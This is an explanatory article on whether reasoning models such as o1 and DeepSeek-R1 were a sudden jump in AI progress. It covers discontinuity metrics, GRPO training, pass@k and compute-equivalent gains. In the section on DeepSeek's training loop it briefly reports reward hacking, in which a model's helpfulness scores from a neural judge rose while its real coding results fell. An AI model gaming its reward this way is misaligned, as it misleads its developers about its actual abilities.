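# Reasoning models and the debate over continuous or sudden AI progress

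## What the continuity debate asks, and what would count as a jump

The continuity debate is about whether AI progress is continuous or sudden. Some researchers, including Paul Christiano, hold that AI capabilities grow along trends that can be extrapolated, so the capability of each new system is roughly predictable from earlier ones. Others, including Eliezer Yudkowsky, hold that a new method can raise capabilities far above any such trend with little warning.

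For years the dispute was mainly about future systems, but reasoning models gave observers a real case to study. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a language model it had trained by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to write a long chain of thought, the intermediate text before a final answer. Scores in mathematics, coding and science rose quickly over the following months, and other laboratories soon had similar models. Observers have disagreed ever since over whether this was a jump or the continuation of an existing trend.

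Whether AI progress is continuous or sudden matters for planning. According to *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in April 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, advanced AI that arrived through a large discontinuity would be more likely to shift power sharply, come sooner than predicted and do harm. If progress is smooth, slightly weaker systems come first, and people can learn from them.

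### Basic terms

Pretraining is the first and traditionally largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. Developers track this stage by the loss, a number that falls as the predictions improve. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. The base model is the model before reasoning training.

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard tests of some ability. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon learn to ace a new benchmark and someone writes a harder one. Scores on the two are not comparable, so they cannot be joined into a long trend line. Two measures try to solve this problem. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single score for each model. The time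 horizon, from the evaluation nonprofit METR, is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

Many charts in the debate use a logarithmic scale, on which each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount. When the vertical axis is logarithmic and the horizontal axis shows time, a straight line means exponential growth, as Lee notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) about METR's chart. In OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy, the logarithmic axis is the horizontal one, which shows the amount of computation. A straight line there is much less impressive because, as the philosopher Toby Ord points out in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025), it means computation must grow exponentially to keep accuracy rising at a constant pace.

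### How AI Impacts measures a discontinuity

Developers use the language of jumps freely. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called GPT-6 Astra a "generational leap" on its release in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026). A claim of that kind is hard to check without an earlier trend and a unit, and AI Impacts supplies both. It defines a discontinuity as abrupt progress far above what extrapolation would have led one to expect, and it states the size in years of progress at the earlier rate:

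discontinuity in years = (new value − last value) ÷ earlier yearly rate − years elapsed

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives the example of a quantity that stood at 600 units five years ago, had been growing by two units a year, and reaches 800 with a new development. At the old rate, the gain of 200 units would take 100 years. Subtracting the five years that passed leaves a discontinuity of 95 years. For an exponential trend, the calculation uses ratios instead of differences. If a quantity has doubled every year and then rises eightfold in one year, it has made three years of progress in one, which is a discontinuity of two years. Because the formula subtracts the time that has passed, a long standstill followed by a rapid catch-up to the old trend does not count as a discontinuity.

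AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it equals at least ten years of progress at the previous rate, and large if it equals at least a hundred. It excludes cases where a quantity rises from zero, because any first step would then count as infinitely many years of progress.

The earlier trend is hard to choose. AI Impacts reassesses it at each data point, using only the data before it, and requires at least two earlier points. The researchers assume a straight line or an exponential curve unless the data clearly have another shape, and favour the exponential when in doubt. They use the average rate of progress between the first and last points of the stretch they have chosen. When progress appears to have entered a faster phase, they count one surprising point as a discontinuity. They start a new trend only after two such points in a row, beginning at the third. They also judge whether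 each discontinuity is robust, meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend rather than a stray point in noisy data.

These judgements can greatly change the measured size of a jump. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if one expects ship size to grow exponentially. If one instead expects growth to follow a hyperbolic curve, which steepens towards a vertical line and fits the record of Royal Navy ships well, it was 11 or 13 years ahead.

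With this method, AI Impacts examined 38 trends from about 21 areas of technology. Twenty of the trends contained at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 15 contained one of a hundred years or more. In total, 63 separate events produced 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only ten events produced a discontinuity that was both large and robust. They include the first transatlantic telegraph cable, at 2,085 years for the speed of a short message, and nuclear weapons, at about 7,000 years for the energy released per weight of explosive. In AI, the ratings of the best chess programs showed no discontinuity of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018. Neither did error rates in image recognition with the arrival of AlexNet, the neural network that won the field's main contest in 2012.

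These figures overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for trends that seemed likely to contain them. The group offers the counts only as a loose upper bound. Even in this sample, only about 1.4 per cent of new data points were large and robust discontinuities, but they accounted for 14 per cent of all progress in an average trend, so they still matter for forecasting. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no argument strong enough to raise the odds of a large jump in AI above the low rate for technology in general, though it called the question open. That page dates from an earlier stage, when the group had verified only around five cases.

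The thresholds suit ships and explosives better than language models. Suppose the best model scores 40 per cent on a benchmark and scores have been rising by ten points a year. A perfect score the next year would be six years of progress in one, a discontinuity of five years, so no result on that benchmark could reach the ten-year threshold. On a benchmark where every model had been stuck at 2 per cent, the threshold would be too easy to pass, because almost any gain would amount to decades of progress at the earlier rate. Measuring jumps in years of progress is still useful for AI, but ten years is a poor threshold in a field where a lead of one or two years can span several generations of models.

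### A new method, a higher level, a steeper slope

Arguments about reasoning models often confuse three questions: whether the method was new, whether performance made a level jump (a one-time rise above the earlier trend line), and whether the slope changed (a lasting change in the rate of progress). The answers can differ, as an invented example shows. On an index with no maximum score, the best model has gained ten points a year and stands at 40 in year 4. Developers then adopt a new way of training.

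| Year | New method, trend unchanged | New method, level jump | New method, slope change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 5 | 50 | 80 | 60 |
| 6 | 60 | 90 | 80 |
| 7 | 70 | 100 | 100 |
| 8 | 80 | 110 | 120 |

Where the trend is unchanged, the method may be entirely original, and may even be the only thing that kept progress from stalling, but the trend line doesn't show this. In the level jump, four years of progress happen in year 5, a discontinuity of three years, and then the old pace returns. In the slope change, years 5 and 6 each add a lead of only one year over the old rate, and from year 7 the trend under the AI Impacts rule would be twenty points a year, leaving no lead at all. Both paths reach 100 in year 7. Someone who saw only the scores for years 4 and 7 could not tell them apart, though they imply different forecasts for every later year. A jump can also occur without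 a new method, if a developer suddenly spends far more on the old one.

History has examples of each pattern. Penicillin was a new treatment, but AI Impacts found no ten-year discontinuity in American deaths from syphilis. The land speed record went from rising 1.8 miles per hour a year to rising 164 at about the time of the first jet-propelled car. Measured against a single straight line through all the records, it shows no ten-year discontinuity, but splitting the records into several trends gives discontinuities of 12 to 25 years. In 1987, the superconductor YBCO brought both a discontinuity and faster growth. It put the record for the highest temperature at which any material superconducts 140 years ahead of the previous trend, and the yearly gain in that record went from 0.41 to 5.7 kelvin.

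The same ambiguity surrounds AI progress in 2026. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, discusses a METR report on Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. He accepts that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos with no other change in the rate of progress, but argues that the company's unreleased models rule this out and show a faster rate. Pretraining loss at OpenAI looks more like a simple change in rate. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fit two straight lines to the company's figures and find that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, some seven times as fast. Toby Ord has suggested that the shape may be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this in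 *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, but grants that there is little test data.

That series also shows that whether AI progress looks like a jump depends on the metric, so a claim that AI did or did not jump should name the quantity it refers to. The loss of OpenAI's base models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, although reasoning models arrived during that period, in September 2024. Their arrival did not show up in pretraining loss because, as Mint's *Explained* reports from OpenAI's own list of caveats, chain-of-thought reasoning does not lower perplexity, even though it drastically raises capability.

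Continuous progress can also be very fast. A quantity that doubles every six months grows about a thousandfold in five years without departing from its trend. AI Impacts makes the same point about an intelligence explosion, the hypothetical process in which AI systems speed up the work of improving AI. Each step would be only a little faster than the last, so the process would not strictly be a discontinuity, but it could look much like one to people. METR's time horizons have grown at roughly this pace. Lee gives about four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours for the later figure. Continuous progress could therefore have been predicted from the earlier trend, but it may still be too fast for people to react in time.

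### The models in the dispute

The table sets out the models on which the argument mostly turns, with the flagships of November 2026 for orientation.

| Release | Model | Developer | Place in the sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | Leading model before reasoning training |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | OpenAI | First public reasoning model |
| December 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Full version of o1-preview |
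| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | Reasoning model with freely downloadable weights |
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | Successor to o1; OpenAI announced results in December 2024 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Reasoning built into the main product line |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Flagship at its release |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | Current flagship |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | Current flagship |
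| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Current flagship |

The November dates come from TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup based on vendors' own announcements. Releases have become far more frequent over the period. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a Hindi newspaper article, counts 44 major models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November. With releases this frequent, a gain that would once have arrived in a single model may now reach the public in several smaller steps and look like a steeper slope rather than a jump.

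### Where the readings part

People can accept all of these definitions and still disagree about reasoning models. Five points divide them.

One test is whether the advance was foreseeable. If careful forecasters expected it at about the time it came, it fits a continuous picture even if it is large. A smooth curve for some technical quantity does not settle the matter, because people want to foresee abilities. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, remarked of OpenAI's loss figures that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss.

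The size of the gains relative to earlier trends depends on the metric and on the historical period used as the baseline.

Third, a reasoning model may score higher than an earlier model partly because it uses many times more computation on each answer. If so, the gain could be smaller when both models use the same amount.

When rivals match a result within months, the ingredients were probably already widely available, and no single developer gains a long lead. Fast replication is weaker evidence about the size of the advance, since a discovery can be both sudden and easy to imitate.

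The remaining question is whether reasoning training created new ability or released what the base model already had. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), leans towards the second view, writing that the various later methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from pretraining. If he is right, reasoning training drew on ability that had built up gradually, and pretraining is the trend to extrapolate. If reasoning models can instead solve problems that their base models would fail in any number of attempts, then reasoning training added a source of capability that was not part of the earlier trend.

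## How reasoning models are trained and how they use extra computing

To make a reasoning model, a developer gives a base model problems whose answers a program can check, then adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that succeed more likely. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, credits a large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm but gives no details. The Chinese developer DeepSeek was much more open. It posted *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) in January 2025, and Guo, Yang and colleagues published a revised version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), in *Nature* that September.

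DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. It trained DeepSeek-R1 with extra stages that made the model's reasoning easier to read and its answers more useful in conversation. R1-Zero is the better guide to what reinforcement learning does, because reinforcement learning is the only difference between it and its base model.

### The training loop

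Developers had often taught models to reason by having them imitate worked solutions that people had written. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs only a way to check the final answer. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The developer draws a batch of questions with known answers.
2. The current model writes several attempts at each question, each with a chain of thought and a final answer. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
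3. A program compares each final answer with the correct one, or runs the model's code against tests, and assigns a reward, typically 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. A learning algorithm adjusts the model to make the successful attempts more probable and the failed ones less so.
5. The adjusted model attempts the next batch.

Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts.

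DeepSeek added a second, equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format, but did not tell the model how to reason. Since the accuracy check covers only the final answer, a chain of reasoning in which two errors cancel out gets the same accuracy reward as a sound one. DeepSeek also tried scoring the individual steps of a chain, but found it hard to define a step and to judge whether one was right.

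It also avoided using a neural network to judge the reasoning tasks, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. *DeepSeek-R1* documents a case in which the helpfulness scores given by a neural network kept rising during training while the model's results on competitive programming problems fell. The need for a reliable check limits what the loop can teach. DeepSeek left proofs out of its mathematics questions because a program cannot easily tell whether a proof is correct.

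### Group Relative Policy Optimization

For the fourth step DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that its researchers had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1-preview. GRPO scores each answer against the other answers to the same question. This relative score is the advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

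Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question and three are correct. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is 0.484. Each correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = 1.29, and each wrong answer has (0 − 0.375) ÷ 0.484 = −0.77. The three positive values and the five negative ones add up to zero. Other groups of eight give different values:

| Correct answers out of eight | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
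|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

Training therefore reinforces a rare right answer to a hard question more strongly than another right answer to an easy one. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, none is better than the average and the model learns nothing from the group. The training method in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) discards such groups.

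The loop can therefore start only on questions the base model sometimes solves. If the model solves a question once in a hundred attempts, a group of 16 attempts has about a 15 per cent chance of containing a success. A reward for correct answers gives the model nothing to learn from on a question it never solves.

GRPO then adjusts the model to maximise an objective. In the form that DeepSeek gives for R1-Zero, this is the average, over all questions and all answers in each group, of

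min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − βD

Here A is the advantage, and ρ is the probability of this answer under the model being adjusted, divided by its probability under the version that wrote it. Raising ρ raises the objective when A is positive and lowers it when A is negative, so training makes the model more likely to write the answer in the first case and less likely in the second.

The clip function keeps each update small by holding ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, once a correct answer from the group with three successes is 1.2 times as probable as before, the first term stays at 1.2 × 1.29, and raising the probability further gains nothing. For a wrong answer, the gain stops when its probability has fallen to 0.8 times the old value. DeepSeek used a much looser limit, ε = 10, in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1. Guo and colleagues warn that a low limit discards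 the learning signal from many tokens, while a high one can make training unstable.

The last term, βD, is a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. If x is the reference copy's probability for an answer divided by the current model's, then D = x − log x − 1, which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. DeepSeek set the weight β to only 0.001 and replaced the reference copy with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could move far from where it began over the whole run.

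GRPO's main advantage is that it needs less computing. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older and widely used algorithm, usually needs a second neural network, about as large as the model being trained, to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead. DeepSeek compared the two on a set of mathematics problems and found PPO considerably worse with its usual settings but nearly as good after careful tuning. This was one comparison on a fairly small model, but it suggests that reasoning models' gains did not depend on GRPO in particular.

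### What happened to R1-Zero during training

DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students. At the start of training, the model solved 15.6 per cent of the problems on an average attempt. After training, it solved 71.0 per cent according to the January 2025 version of the paper and 77.9 per cent according to the *Nature* version. Both versions report a score of 86.7 per cent when the most common answer from many attempts is used.

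On MATH, an easier set of problems graded by difficulty from 1 to 5, accuracy on the three lowest levels quickly reached 90 to 95 per cent and stayed there. Accuracy on level 5 rose from about 55 to about 90 per cent during training.

The responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, though DeepSeek did not ask for longer ones. DeepSeek attributes this growth to the model learning to use more thinking time to check its work and try other approaches. The count of words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" rose five- to sevenfold.

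Some of the extra length could instead come from how the training algorithm weights tokens. The version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* averages over the tokens of each answer, so the penalty per token in a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens is a tenth of that in a wrong answer of 1,000. If DeepSeek kept this weighting for R1-Zero, training discouraged long wrong answers less strongly than short ones.

R1-Zero's curve also has a jump. DeepSeek capped each response at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, then doubled the cap to 65,536, and both accuracy and length rose sharply. The January paper had described the improvement as steady, and the *Nature* version added the change of cap. DeepSeek also highlights an "aha moment", when the model suddenly began using the word "wait" far more often as it reconsidered its work. The large spikes in that word came after step 8,000, close to the change of cap,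 so raising the cap may explain part of what looks like a spontaneous change.

To make R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable examples of reasoning, then alternated reinforcement learning with further training on selected examples. The model scored only 59.0 per cent on AIME after the first stage, well below R1-Zero, and 79.8 per cent when finished. The additional stages thus brought little improvement over R1-Zero in competition mathematics. They helped far more with general conversation, where R1's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 test was 87.6 per cent, compared with 24.7 per cent for R1-Zero.

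### One long chain or many attempts

Inference compute, or test-time compute, is the computing a model uses to answer a question. Inference scaling means using more of it on each question to improve performance. The two basic ways to do this are to let the model write a longer chain of thought and to combine many separate attempts.

More thinking does not help with every question. Noam Brown, one of o1's researchers, says in Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team* that someone who does not know the capital of Bhutan gains nothing from two years of thought. More thought does help with a Sudoku puzzle, because a person can work through the possibilities and easily recognise the solution. Brown expects extra thinking to help where correct answers are hard to find but easy to check.

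In a longer chain, the model can build on its earlier work and go back to a mistake. R1 writes longer chains for harder problems. On problems from 2024 mathematics competitions, it used fewer than 7,000 tokens for the simple ones and more than 18,000 for the hardest. It averaged 8,793 tokens per problem and solved 61.8 per cent of them. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without reasoning training, averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7 per cent.

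Giving GPT-4o several separate attempts does not make up this difference. Sixteen of its answers use about 11,400 tokens in total, more than one average answer from R1, but when DeepSeek took the most common of the sixteen, GPT-4o's score barely improved. On the AIME, a vote among 64 answers raised it only from 9.3 to 13.4 per cent. DeepSeek attributes this to the attempts being independent, which means the model cannot use one to correct another. However, GPT-4o is not R1's base model, so part of the gap may come from pretraining.

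### pass@k

Researchers measure the potential of repeated attempts by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose the model solves a question with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so all k fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is what remains:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

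If a model has a 5 per cent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt (p = 0.05), the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40 per cent. With 64 attempts, it is 96 per cent. A model that is usually wrong can therefore have a very high pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts.

The formula applies to a single question and gives wrong results if p is a benchmark's average score. R1's pass@1 on the AIME was 79.8 per cent. If it had that chance on every problem, it would almost certainly solve them all given 64 attempts at each. The actual pass@64 was 90.0 per cent, so R1 never found the right answer to a tenth of the problems. Most problems were easy for it, and a few were almost impossible.

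### Voting and checking

A high pass@k is useful only if someone can pick out the correct answer. The simplest method is to take the most common answer, which researchers call majority voting, consensus or self-consistency. The correct answer can win without a majority. If a model gives the right answer 30 per cent of the time and spreads its errors evenly over seven wrong answers, each wrong answer appears only 10 per cent of the time, so with enough samples the right answer is nearly always the most common.

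Voting fails when the most common answer is wrong. Suppose each attempt has a 30 per cent chance of giving the right answer and a 50 per cent chance of giving one particular wrong answer. A vote among 64 attempts is then right in fewer than 4 per cent of cases, and more attempts would lower that share further. Pass@64 is practically 100 per cent, because at least one of the 64 attempts is almost certain to be right.

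o1's results contain a possible trace of this effect. In the biology part of GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, voting among 64 answers scored 68.4 per cent against 69.2 for a single attempt. The difference is small enough to be chance. It may also be the balance between questions where voting helped and questions where it hurt.

A checker can find a correct answer even when few attempts reach it. OpenAI entered a version of o1 with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where it could submit 50 programs per problem. The system wrote many candidates and chose among them with tests and a learned scoring function. It earned 213 points, while choosing submissions at random would have averaged 156. When OpenAI relaxed the limit to 10,000 submissions per problem, the score rose to 362 without any selection, above the gold-medal threshold. In that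 case the contest's judging served as the checker, which is rarely available in ordinary use.

### OpenAI's announcement of o1

OpenAI announced o1 on 12 September 2024 and released o1-preview the same day. The announcement opens with two charts of o1's accuracy on the AIME. One plots accuracy against the computing OpenAI used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the computing o1 used to answer. In both charts, accuracy rises steadily as computing increases on a logarithmic scale.

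If accuracy rose 20 points with each tenfold increase in computing, going from 20 to 80 per cent would take three such increases, or a thousand times the computing. The trend must flatten eventually, since accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. The charts are evidence that more computing kept helping over the range OpenAI tested, but they do not show how far beyond it the gains would continue.

OpenAI printed no amounts of computing on the charts' axes. Readers can estimate ratios from the spacing of the points, but they cannot work out how much computing an answer used, or how o1's reinforcement learning compared in size with its pretraining. They also cannot compare the amounts of computing on the two charts. This matters because a developer pays for training once but pays for inference on every question, so a tenfold increase in inference raises the cost of every answer.

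The scores show how far o1 had moved from GPT-4o:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, single attempt | 9.3% | 44.6% | 74.4% |
| AIME 2024, vote among 64 | 13.4% | 56.7% | 83.3% |
| GPQA Diamond, single attempt | 50.6% | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| MATH, single attempt | 60.3% | 85.5% | 94.8% |
| Codeforces rating (programming contests) | 808 | 1,258 | 1,673 |

These figures come from the announcement's appendix. The main text gives GPT-4o's AIME score as 12 per cent instead of 9.3, but this difference is small compared with the gap to o1's 74. When OpenAI sampled 1,000 answers per problem and ranked them with a learned scoring function, o1 reached 93 per cent. Voting added about 9 points to o1's score and about 4 to GPT-4o's, so most of the gap was already there with one attempt each. However, OpenAI generally ran o1 at its maximum setting for inference compute, so the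 two models' single attempts did not use equal amounts of compute.

### How the method had developed by 2026

Researchers kept using the basic loop, with many small changes. *Improving Reasoning with Rollout Agreement for Group-Based Policy Optimization* (2026) still uses GRPO as its baseline. Its variant beats plain GRPO by 6.0 points on pass@1 across five mathematics benchmarks (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.6) and by 2.1 points on pass@4.

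The larger change was that attempts could include the use of tools. R1 could not use search engines or calculators. *AgentMath* (2025) uses GRPO to train a mathematics model that calls on tools as it reasons, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) also applies the algorithm to reasoning with tools. Both leave out the penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. *AgentMath* also loosens the upper clipping limit so that rare but useful tokens can become more probable.

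The same loop can train agents, which are models that carry out a task through a long series of actions such as editing files and running code. This training is slower because a program can compare two numbers instantly but may need much longer to test software. Guo and colleagues say they did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because evaluation was slow, and R1 improved only modestly on DeepSeek's earlier model in that area. METR's time horizons indicate that by early 2026 models could complete much longer tasks.

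Developers also began to let users choose how much effort a model puts into an answer. A model can respond quickly and cheaply or think at length, so its score depends on the effort setting on any benchmark where thinking helps. A comparison between two models needs to state the setting used for each.

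## The case that reasoning models were a jump

People who see reasoning models as a jump claim that reinforcement learning brought a gain that more pretraining would not soon have brought. The research could still have been long and gradual, provided that performance rose abruptly once the method worked. Researchers can work for years on a method without improving on existing models, then overtake those models within months. Noam Brown told Sequoia Capital that o1 was not "an overnight thing" and that much of the research behind it had failed.

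### A new quantity to scale

Before o1, developers improved language models largely by pretraining bigger models on more text. Brown described a common worry that this was becoming too expensive and that the supply of text might run out. He called the new method a "different dimension for scaling" that was still "pretty untapped", and concluded that the ceiling on AI performance was much higher than many people thought. This prospect mattered more to him than what o1-preview could already do. His colleague Ilge Akkaya called the o1 models "fundamentally different" from earlier language models. OpenAI was a little more cautious in its announcement, writing that the constraints on scaling the method differed substantially from those on pretraining and that it was still investigating them.

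When developers have put little computing into a training method, they can scale it up several times over with little extra computing. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of computing for pretraining and one unit for reinforcement learning. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning takes nine more units, compared with 900 more for pretraining. If each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises scores noticeably, the developer can make one or two such increases quickly, until reinforcement learning uses as much computing as pretraining. After that, progress depends again on how fast the total computing budget grows. This is a reason to expect a burst of rapid progress, but it does not establish how much each increase raises scores.

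Earlier AI systems had also gained from extra thinking. Brown pointed out that AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, took about 30 seconds per move and was noticeably worse than top human players if it had to move instantly. But AlphaGo used Monte Carlo tree search, a way of exploring possible moves that works well in Go and fails in poker. o1 reasons in text, so the same procedure applies to mathematics, programming and science. On this account, the advance was a general way to get better answers by using more computing.

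The method also surprised some of the people who built it. Hunter Lightman, who had spent most of his two and a half years at OpenAI trying to improve its models' mathematics, said the new method outscored every system the company had built specifically for that purpose. He had not expected a model that predicts one token at a time to detect a mistake and go back. Brown recalled that the team had debated how to produce such behaviour, then saw it emerge when they let the model reason for longer. These researchers were promoting a product they had just released, and Brown had believed from the start that something in this direction would work. Still, if Lightman did not expect this from inside OpenAI, outsiders were even less likely to predict which method would succeed.

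### Epoch AI's estimate of the gain

A new quantity to scale does not amount to a jump unless the gain is large. In August 2025, Epoch AI tried to measure it by asking how much more pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. The resulting factor is the compute-equivalent gain. The calculation has five steps:

1. Collect the benchmark scores and training compute of several models from one family, such as OpenAI's GPT series.
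2. Fit a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens at both ends, to show what score to expect from each amount of pretraining compute.
3. Pair a reasoning model with the model that its developer probably started from.
4. Read the curve backwards to find the pretraining compute that corresponds to the reasoning model's score.
5. Divide that amount by the compute the developer used to train the other model of the pair.

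In its simplest form, the sigmoid is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(x − m)))

Here x is the base-10 logarithm of compute, m is the value of x at which the score is 50 per cent, and k sets how steeply the curve rises. Solving for x gives the formula for the fourth step:

x = m + ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) ÷ k

As an illustration, take a model that used one unit of compute and scores 50 per cent. Assume that each tenfold increase in compute triples its ratio of right to wrong answers. Ten units would then give three right answers for each wrong one, or 75 per cent, and 100 units would give nine to one, or 90 per cent. A reasoning model that scores 75 per cent has a compute-equivalent gain of 10, and one that scores 90 per cent has a gain of 100. The answer changes a great deal with the slope of the curve:

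| Reasoning model's score | Gain if the ratio doubles per tenfold compute | Gain if it triples | Gain if it quadruples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 38x | 10x | 6x |
| 80% | 100x | 18x | 10x |
| 90% | 1,480x | 100x | 38x |

Epoch AI found a gain of about 9x for o1 at its high effort setting over GPT-4o on GPQA Diamond. It repeated the calculation for o1-preview and o3, and for two other benchmarks, the hardest level of MATH and OTIS Mock AIME, a practice version of the AIME. It also compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The estimates for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were broadly similar, ranging from 1x (no gain) to 100x, with a central value of around 10x.

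The developers probably increased training compute by less than 20 per cent to get this gain, which would otherwise have taken roughly ten times as much pretraining. This contrast is the best quantitative argument for a jump. However, it leaves out the extra compute each answer uses, and the Claude figures suggest that longer thinking accounts for about half of the gain.

The number of years this saved developers depends on how fast their pretraining compute was growing. If a developer had been quadrupling its pretraining compute every year, a tenfold increase would have taken 1.7 years and a hundredfold increase 3.3 years. With yearly doubling, they would have taken 3.3 and 6.6 years. All four figures are below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, which is too high to be useful for AI. For very large gains, the wait could be indefinite. Epoch AI notes that there was not enough text in 2025 to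 pretrain a model many orders of magnitude larger than the biggest of that year, although synthetic data might have helped.

Epoch AI also thinks the gain was plausibly larger, at least on these benchmarks, than the gain from the Transformer, the network design behind modern language models. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article in Epoch AI's newsletter three months earlier, put the Transformer's gain at 10x to 50x at large scale. The comparison is shaky because a central estimate of 10x for reasoning would only match the bottom of that range, and because Josephson's team used pretraining loss rather than benchmark scores.

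A gain of 10x would be unusual but not unique. Josephson quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and occasionally 10x. Several earlier techniques for improving models after pretraining brought gains of similar size on particular tasks. Reasoning training stands out more for how many benchmarks it improved at once.

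The exact figure is doubtful for several reasons. OpenAI may have built o3 on GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning training. Epoch AI had too few data points to fit curves for DeepSeek, Qwen or Grok, so the estimate depends on two companies' models. Some models may have seen test questions during training. Reasoning models also write much longer outputs, so the estimated gain varies with how much thinking the tester allows.

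One of the likely errors makes the gain look too small. Newer models in a family have better pretraining methods as well as more compute, but the curve is drawn as if compute produced the whole improvement. This makes the curve too steep, and a steeper curve gives a smaller gain, as the table above shows. Despite these problems, Epoch AI considers the estimates fairly strong evidence of a very large algorithmic improvement on some benchmarks. That seems right, though the evidence for a large gain is much stronger than the evidence for the specific figure of ten.

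### Yudkowsky's argument for sudden gains

Eliezer Yudkowsky made a more general argument in written discussions with Paul Christiano in September 2021. Christiano held that before any very powerful AI system there will be a slightly worse one that can do almost as much. Yudkowsky agreed that there will be a precursor, but denied that it must have a comparable effect. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of the brain machinery of humans but nothing like a tenth of humans' impact on the world. He also argued that no cryptocurrency with most of Bitcoin's ideas handled a tenth as many transactions a year earlier.

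Small changes can have such large effects when a process has a threshold. Yudkowsky's example was a nuclear chain reaction, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If each neutron leads to 0.999 new ones on average, the number of neutrons shrinks about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations, but if each leads to 1.001, the number grows about 22,000-fold.

Long reasoning has a milder version of this property. A model that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time completes a 50-step chain without error 8 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it succeeds 61 per cent of the time. Learning to catch mistakes could therefore turn a model that nearly always fails at long problems into one that usually solves them. But the rise is steep rather than abrupt, and someone who tracked the error rate per step could have predicted it.

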